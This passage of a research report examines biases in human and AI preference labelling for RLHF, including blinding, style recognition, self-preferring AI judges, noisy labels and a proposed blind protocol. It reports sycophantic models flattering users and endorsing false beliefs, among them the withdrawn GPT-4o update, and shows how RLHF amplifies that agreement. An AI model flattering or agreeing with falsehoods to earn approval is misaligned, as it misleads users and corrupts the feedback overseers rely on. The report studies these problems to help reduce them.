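By contrast, studies that compare separate trials have found no clear average effect of blinding assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies comparing trials with and without blinded assessors. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13), almost no difference. The later MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), also found no evidence of an average difference from blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors.

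Both sets of findings can be right, because separate trials differ in more than blinding. For example, a treatment might halve the odds of a bad outcome (an odds ratio of 0.50) in trials with blinded assessors, while the unblinded trials enrol sicker patients, for whom the true odds ratio is 0.78. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the effect by 36%, those trials will also report 0.50, and comparing the two groups of trials will not reveal the bias. Comparing two assessors within one trial avoids this problem, because the patients and the treatment are the same. The figure of 1.01 also combines subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which an assessor's hopes can hardly change.

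Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed both kinds of comparison in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and pointed out that unblinded trials may overestimate a treatment's benefit in some circumstances and underestimate it in others. If half of all assessors favoured the new treatment and half distrusted it, the average bias could be zero even though nearly every trial was biased. The same could happen with labellers if some are excited about a new model and others are attached to the old one.

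The within-trial figure of 36% could be higher than in a typical trial, because few investigators use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those who do may already suspect that their outcome is easy to bias. Pitre and colleagues concluded, with low certainty, that blinding may have a modest effect in some situations. The MetaBLIND researchers said that blinding might be less important than people think, but they noted imprecise estimates and remaining differences between trials, and recommended that trials keep using blinding.

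Developers can run within-trial comparisons much more easily than doctors can, because a pair of answers does not change between readings. A developer could randomly assign labellers to three groups and give each group the same pairs, showing the models' names to the first, swapped names to the second and no names to the third. Comparing a new blind project with an older one that showed names would be less informative, because the prompts, models and labellers would probably have changed too.

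## Cues in the answer itself that blinding does not remove

An attentive labeller may recognise a model's writing style even when its name is hidden. An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the labeller, sounding certain or looking thorough. These qualities influence labellers who don't know which model wrote the answer, so hiding the name doesn't remove their effect.

### Recognising a model by its style

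A program can usually identify a chatbot from a single answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). It correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Layout and length explain little of the classifier's accuracy. In a test with four smaller models, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 93.0% when the researchers limited answers to one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without bold type or lists. It stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the answers.

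Newer chatbots can do much the same without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed them a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model wrote it, with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 97.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 99.8%. For texts by eight other developers' models, the figures were 19.8% and 35.1%. Both chatbots rarely named the exact model, especially if it was new. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

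Some of the clues these chatbots cited are simple enough for a person to learn. GPT models tend to leave out the comma before the last item in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

There is less evidence on how well people can tell models apart. When Sun and the other researchers tried it with two models, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

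More studies have asked people to tell AI writing from human writing. In *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), the 214 participants were right about 59% of the time and barely improved with practice. But experience with chatbots seems to matter a great deal. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles. Professional labellers read chatbot answers all day, so they are probably closer to these frequent users. None of these studies tested whether experienced labellers can tell one model from another, which is harder.

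Guessing which model wrote an answer produces less bias than seeing its name, because some guesses are wrong. Suppose a favourable name raises a model's share of wins by 7 points, about half the effect Haverals and Martin found, and labellers trust their guesses as much as a printed name. If they guess right 65% of the time, the other 35% of guesses help the wrong model, so the net gain is 7 × (0.65 - 0.35), or about 2 points. At the classifier's 97% accuracy, the gain would be 6.6 points. People probably trust a guess less than a label, so both figures are likely too high.

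Style also reveals little when both answers come from the same model, as they often do in RLHF. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart answers that one model had written under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. The classifiers were right at most 59.6% of the time when choosing between two settings, against 50% for guessing. Old and new versions of a company's model are probably easier to tell apart than that, but harder than models from different companies. The classifier picked the right one of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

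### AI judges that favour their own answers without seeing names

Style and content can bias an LLM judge even when it sees no model names. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients, then ranked all eight answers to each question from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), with the names hidden and the order randomised.

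The researchers' main measure, answer rank bias, compares how different judges rank the same answer:

Answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges - rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is +2. A good answer does not create a bias by itself, because its quality affects both ranks.

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed some bias. The table shows four of the models, with average ranks calculated from the study's published results.

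| Model | Average rank from the other seven judges | Average rank from itself | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Counting how often a model picks its own answer would be a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers and still overrated them. However, answer rank bias is limited by how highly the other judges rank a model's answers. They placed Opus's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1, however much it favoured itself.

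The measure also counts some of the bias twice. When a judge moves its own answer up the list, it pushes other answers down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. If all eight models favoured themselves equally, each would need to move its own answer up only about 1.07 positions to produce an average of 1.22.

When the researchers showed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore offered no protection here.

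A model can prefer its own answer without recognising it, presumably because it writes with the length, evidence and level of detail that it also rates highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* can't show whether a model was sometimes right to rank its own answer higher, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. It also provides no direct evidence about people, who usually have no answer of their own in the comparison.

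Other measures of self-preference may exaggerate it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated the bias against a corrected baseline. On a set of maths problems, the measured bias fell by more than half for each of five judges and disappeared for one.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise who had written each answer. They gave five models multiple-choice questions about long texts and had them judge each other's answers. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing one was right, replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to pick it. Judges reacted less to the same edits when neither answer was their own, so the edits probably worked by hiding the author rather than by making the answer worse.

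The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both were in its own style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. With no difference in style left, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Disguising the style therefore can't make a judge neutral. Human labellers would also still prefer an answer they agree with, however well its style was disguised.

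### Answers that agree with the user

Like Clever Hans, a model in RLHF learns whatever earns a reward, and agreeing with people is one way to earn it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of an answer predicted labellers' choices in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. But the effects were modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers.

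In a second test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the appeal of agreement, because the plain correction gave no explanation, while the researchers had selected the agreeing answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, though the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

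Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the agreeing answers and the explained corrections. The workers mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They were also not allowed to look anything up, and some were probably persuaded by a well-written falsehood.

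Agreement may have a stronger effect when it is with the person giving the rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic version, which took the user's side, or one that did not.

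In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic version also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The difference in ratings came from what the chatbot said, so it would have appeared in a blind comparison too.

People who only read someone else's conversation seem less susceptible to flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to flatter users who asked opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy. People who had not asked the questions chose the flattering version only about half the time, while LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

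These studies used different questions and measures, but together they suggest that flattery works mainly on the person it is aimed at. If so, having different people write the prompts and judge the answers, as Lambert discusses, would reduce the problem. It would not help with convincing falsehoods, which also misled Sharma's independent crowdworkers.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account in May, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

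Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

Blinding would probably not have changed the result of the user test. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so excitement about a new model can hardly explain why users liked it. The experts who noticed a problem knew they were testing a new model. They also knew what to look for, and in this case their judgment was more useful than approval from users with few expectations.

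OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch when testers raise concerns about a model's behaviour, even if the user tests look good.

### Warning people about sycophancy

Telling people about a bias is an obvious remedy, but it did little for the people Pfungst told about their head movements. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested it with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. The others saw a banner throughout the chat, which said one of three things:

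- the chatbot was an AI;
- it was an AI and might agree with users even when they were wrong;
- it might do this, and such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their sense of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

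The contrast between perception and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is not much less than the smaller changes in trust. The researchers also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Only one of the four results for the sycophancy warnings, the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends, met that standard. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warnings have little influence than that they have no influence.

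The longer warning also lowered ratings of the chatbot's responses by 0.14 standard deviations. A similar warning might make labellers slightly stricter with sycophantic answers. However, the experiment can't show whether a warning would lead people to prefer a more honest chatbot, because all participants used the sycophantic one.

### Confidence, length and layout

Readers also tend to trust answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) instructed models to write either cautiously or with authority, and in simple or complex language, without telling the raters. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the 1,500 answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

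Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of the answers themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had. Crowdworkers underreported errors by about 5 percentage points in cautious answers and 22 in assertive ones. If 30% of each kind of answer contained errors, crowdworkers would report errors in about 25% of the cautious answers but only 8% of the assertive ones. The researchers acknowledged that their checks were not strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

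Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores, because a model may sound more confident when it has a better answer. The finding about missed errors is stronger evidence of bias, because it comes from comparing crowdworkers' judgments with a separate check of the same answers.

Asking labellers to rate accuracy separately from quality may not solve this. In an earlier test, Hosking and his colleagues included some answers to the wrong prompt. Labellers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that labellers subconsciously form an overall impression of an answer, which then affects their more detailed ratings.

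Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness as well as flattery. In existing preference data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But the answers also differed in other ways, and perhaps better answers tended to use lists.

To separate the features, the researchers had a model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. They then had it rewritten again without that feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs.

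When researchers isolated these features, lists were more strongly linked to people's choices than in the existing data, and jargon was less strongly linked. People therefore seem to like lists for their own sake, but their apparent taste for jargon may have come partly from other qualities of the answers that contained it.

Models often had stronger preferences than people did. Across the five features, reward models and LLM judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also typically ranked an answer 1.31 places higher if it was twice as long, although longer answers may also have contained more useful detail.

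### What could help instead

Checking facts is the most direct defence against confident or agreeable falsehoods. Sharma's crowdworkers had to judge misconceptions without looking anything up, but a labeller with a search engine and enough time could have settled many of them. Checking would slow labelling, and it would help little with advice about a quarrel or a choice between two poems, where there may be no fact to check.

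Expert raters can catch errors that others miss, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its users did not. Hosking and his colleagues suggest using a smaller group of trained annotators with an incentive to be careful. But experts also have opinions and may find it hard to notice when they are wrong. Mahbub and Feng found a similar weakness in AI judges. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately overall than a smaller Llama model, but less accurately when its own answer was wrong. Human experts might have the same weakness on questions where they have already taken a side, so a second expert with a different view would be a useful check.

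Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature can show whether labellers respond to that feature, which ordinary preference data can't do reliably. Developers can also use them to correct reward models. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original models had not favoured these features more than people did, and retraining made them favour the features too little.

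Developers still have to decide which preferences to correct. Labellers may be right to prefer a numbered list in a recipe, because it makes the recipe easier to follow, but a numbered list would be out of place in a letter of condolence.

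## Which labelling biases a reward model learns

A reward model learns from the prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice. The training data usually leave out what else was on the labeller's screen, how tired the labeller was and which model they hoped would win. If one of these influences choices but is unrelated to the text, its effects tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if it correlates with a feature of the text, such as style or topic, the reward model can learn to score that feature higher or lower.

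### Labels that fall on either answer at random

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the labeller's identity and the day of the week. A source label is also hidden context if the labeller sees it and the reward model doesn't.

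Haverals and Martin had people compare passages by Queneau with passages by GPT-4, and the choices roughly indicate the size of the problem. They did not train a reward model, so the last column below is this report's calculation from their figures. It gives the score gap in GPT-4's favour that the Bradley-Terry formula would fit to each choice rate p, which is the log-odds, log(p/(1 - p)).

| Source labels | GPT-4's passage chosen | Fitted score gap |
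|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | +0.21 |
| Always true | 47.8% | -0.09 |
| Always swapped | 61.5% | +0.47 |
| True or swapped at random | 54.7% | +0.19 |

Swapping the labels moves the gap by 0.56, which matches the odds ratio of 1.75 that Haverals and Martin report (ln 1.75 ≈ 0.56). The passages were the same in every condition, but a reward model trained on these choices could represent the change only as a difference in quality.

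With labels assigned at random, the gap is 0.19, close to the blind figure of 0.21. Each choice is still less reliable than a blind one, but over a large dataset this changes the fitted gap only slightly. Suppose one answer is 1 point better than another, and a favourable label adds 0.28 to the gap while an unfavourable one subtracts 0.28. The better answer wins 78% of the time with the favourable label and 67% with the unfavourable one. The average is about 73%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.98 instead of 1. In a small dataset, one model could still get the better label more often by chance. A developer can prevent this by giving each model each label exactly half the time.

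Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result about how reward models average over hidden context. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer would win against the others. This ranking reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although the poorer students badly need to know about it. Similarly, a mild bias that most labellers share can outweigh the strong, well-founded objections of a few.

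They also propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something outside the text is affecting the labels. On Anthropic data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without any information about it. A developer could use the method to detect that labellers were responding to an unrecorded cue, but not to identify the cue.

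### Labels that go with a style

The cancellation fails if GPT-4's passages always carry the AI label. A reward model trained on those choices would score GPT-4's style 0.30 points lower than one trained on blind choices. If the labels were always swapped, it would score the style 0.26 points higher. The reward model would apply either error to any new text in a similar style, even if the text had no label and whoever wrote it.

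A reward model could easily learn a labelling bias when labellers know which of two models is newer. If the newer model uses more headings and labellers favour it partly because it is new, the reward model may learn to reward headings. Nobody seems to have tested this by training one reward model on blind choices and another on choices made with the models' names showing.

The evidence is better for features that labellers can see in the text. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied four reward models trained on the same preference data. In pairs that differed mainly in whether the answer had a list, the models chose the list 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% for people in the training data. But people who judged the controlled pairs chose lists about as often as the models did, so the gap isn't good evidence that the models exaggerated the human preference.

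A comparison across all five features studied is more convincing. In the controlled pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose the version that exaggerated a feature, while a reward model was more likely to choose it. The correlation between choice and feature averaged -0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model.

Since all four reward models learned from the same data, these correlations can't show that the labels caused the difference. The researchers ran a better test by retraining on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. This cut the average gap between how often models and people chose that version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Labels that consistently go against a visible feature can therefore change how a reward model scores it.

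### Choices that people did not notice had changed

Random mistakes, by contrast, are unrelated to the text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied how well people keep track of their choices and how random mistakes affect a reward model.

In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. One person chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, then on the next page praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

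The 91% figure probably overstates how thoroughly people were fooled. In 69 of the 200 explanations, participants described the answer they had originally chosen, and in only 42 did they clearly describe the swapped one. Most of the others were too vague to tell which answer they described. Some people may have written from memory without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and not mentioned it. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional labelling tools often show both.

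Wu's experiment suggests that written explanations are a poor check on labels, because people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. A developer who suspects that a cue is swaying labellers would learn more by varying the cue than by asking for reasons. The experiment does not show that people's original choices were wrong, because Wu made the swaps after they had chosen.

LLM judges had a different weakness. When Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91.4% of the time.

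In a separate experiment, Wu swapped a random share of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved with 16.3% of labels wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% wrong for one with 2 billion. But the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

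The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this damage, which Wu presents as something standard tests miss. If an answer wins 73% of comparisons, its score gap over the other answer is 1. Swapping 30% of the labels lowers its win rate to 59% and the gap to 0.37. The better answer is still ahead, so the result of a test that only checks which answer scores higher will hardly change. For two nearly equal answers, the formula predicts that the gap will halve when 25% of labels are swapped, which lies between Wu's two figures.

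Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about what people preferred. But the scores that the reward model trained on those labels gave its own picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would wrongly conclude that the answers were improving.

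Other results suggest that random mistakes can do some harm by strengthening a bias already in the data. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between scores and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This result needs repeating on other datasets, because wrong labels on obvious pairs contradict the clearest evidence in the data and might be expected to do more harm. If it holds, cueing is a more serious problem, since expectations influence raters most when two answers are close. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes disagreement as higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so real labelling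 errors are not spread evenly.

### Errors that lean one way

Inconsistent raters may also be biased in one direction. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. Some people rated the same thing very differently. One gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

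In one of the datasets, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Purely random mistakes would not produce this difference. Including the inconsistent raters makes the combined ratings more lenient as well as noisier. A reward model could learn this leniency, because the requests the raters judged are part of its input.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that, in a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The filter was drastic, removing every rater above the median for inconsistency. In the appendix, they count 17 prompts whose verdict changed when they kept only the consistent half of raters and 11 when they kept only the inconsistent half, so the 18.6% may include both groups of prompts.

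Their measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary overall. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who separates mild requests from dangerous ones could look inconsistent, while one who rates every prompt on the theme as dangerous would look consistent. The lenient raters may therefore have been better at telling prompts apart, in which case removing them would make the data worse. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits were poor predictors of who was inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

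Labellers could also share a bias because of their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper sets out this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has no data from labellers.

A large workforce would not solve the problem. If 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes those people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall share of labels favouring that answer rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' fitted scores, however many labels the developer collects.

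Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. The standard correction divides the number of labellers by 1 + (199 × 0.1), or 20.9, so their average judgment is about as precise as that of 48 independent labellers.

The pilot study proposed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would not test labellers either. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness, to three successive versions of an open model and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user. They acknowledge that this can't show whether strained labellers caused any difference between versions. A developer with timestamps and labeller IDs could check more directly whether labellers' choices change after hours of distressing work, ideally by assigning that work at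 random.

### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

Training can turn even a gap of 0.12 into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how, using the case of a user who states a false belief, which the model can either agree with or correct.

They argue that a reward model can learn to favour agreement only from labels that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones precisely when this average is positive.

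An agreeing answer can be favoured over most corrections and still get the lower average score. Suppose it beats nine different corrections 55% of the time each, but beats a tenth, much better correction only 5% of the time. Its log-odds of winning are +0.20 against each of the nine and -2.94 against the tenth. The average is -0.11 because the one strong preference against it outweighs the nine slight preferences for it.

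RLHF then optimises the model for higher reward while keeping it close to the original. In the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before RLHF, and every agreeing answer scores 0.12 higher than every correction. The formula then gives these rates of agreement.

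| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 83% |

The rows differ only in the strength of optimisation, and the bias in the reward is the same throughout. Optimisation has little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief. If the model agrees 0.1% of the time, even a β of 10 would raise that only to about 0.3%.

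In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, and agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. When optimisation is weak, the two groups' average scores are enough to predict whether agreement rises or falls. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

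The proofs assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues also allow for a reward model that fits people's choices imperfectly, but they can then guarantee the direction only if the tilt is large enough. For example, if the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22. A tilt of 0.12 might still cause harm, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

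They also tested existing reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common as the number of answers grew, while on the others it made sycophancy less common. This supports their account of optimisation, but they did not test the labellers behind these reward models, so the results can't establish that biased labels caused the higher scores for agreement.

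They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing this agreement while otherwise changing its effect as little as possible. In the example above, the penalty is 0.12, and the model would keep agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before RLHF.

They did not test this penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty depends on reliably detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false. Agreement can be implicit, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

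A developer could use a similar penalty against a style that labellers favoured because they knew it came from the new model, but would first have to identify that style. Hiding the models' names, or showing each name equally often on each model's answers, can be done without identifying it.

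## A blind protocol for collecting preference data

Each part of a double-blind dowsing test has a counterpart in preference labelling. The last three rows of the table are checks that can reveal that a cue reached labellers, but don't prevent it from doing so.

| In a dowsing test | In preference labelling | What it guards against | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bury the pipe out of sight | Hide model names and versions, and show both answers in the same layout | Source labels | Little, unless labellers should be judging the layout | Recognisable style |
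| Place the pipe at random | Randomise which answer comes first, for every labeller and pair | Position on the screen | Almost nothing | Position can still sway single choices |
| Keep the location from everyone near the dowser | Keep the hypothesis from labellers and from staff who answer their questions | Researchers' hints | Slower, less tailored help | Guidelines still convey the buyer's taste |
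| Give the sealed schedule to someone else | Have someone outside the project hold the code linking answers to models | Leaks through staff | An extra person, and slower repairs | The code holder can leak |
| Agree the number of trials and the pass mark | Fix exclusions and analysis before collecting labels | Picking results afterwards | Less freedom to react to surprises | A poor plan |
| Include spots with no pipe | Include identical or equally good answers | Any cue unrelated to quality | Labels that teach the model nothing | Cues that work only when answers differ |
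| Ask the dowser to find the same spot twice | Repeat pairs with the order swapped | Position and careless choices | Extra labels | Biases that recur both times |
| Compare guesses with the true location | Plant errors in some answers | Length or confidence that hides mistakes | Writing and checking the errors | Questions of taste |

No published project seems to combine all eight for preference data, but researchers used most of them separately in 2025 and 2026, mainly to evaluate finished models.

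### Hiding names, hypotheses and codes

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, came closer to a fully blind protocol than most. They had 149 doctors compare answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT and OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. The doctors did not know which systems they were comparing. Each saw randomly drawn pairs of answers, in random order and with identical formatting. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which.

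Citations can reveal which system wrote an answer, so the researchers hid them from about two-thirds of the doctors. But these doctors still had to say which answer had better sources. The rest saw the citations. The researchers assigned the two displays at random, so they could check how much the missing information mattered, and the results were broadly similar.

Models also open and close their answers in recognisable ways. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on a scale from 0, where two models' answers differ as much as randomly paired answers, to 1, where they differ no more than two answers from the same model. Overall meaning scored 0.905, but stock openings scored 0.115 and stock closings 0.101. A developer could cut these openings and closings before labellers see them. But the reward model would then have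 to train on the shortened answers too, and labellers could no longer mark down an irritating opening.

A labeller who recognises two styles may still not know which one the researchers hope will win. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists scored anonymous interviews by a specially trained chatbot and by the same model without that training. They did not know the hypothesis, the model or which two transcripts belonged together. The trained chatbot typically took 60 turns and the other took 8, so the transcripts looked very different, but a psychiatrist who noticed this would still have had to guess which kind was supposed to be better.

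*Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* gives similar advice for studies in which people can see what they are eating. Hiding the study's purpose may limit expectancy effects even if participants guess their diet correctly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) took a similar approach to collecting preference data on how chatbots use what they remember about a user. Its instructions asked people which answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that a more personal answer was better.

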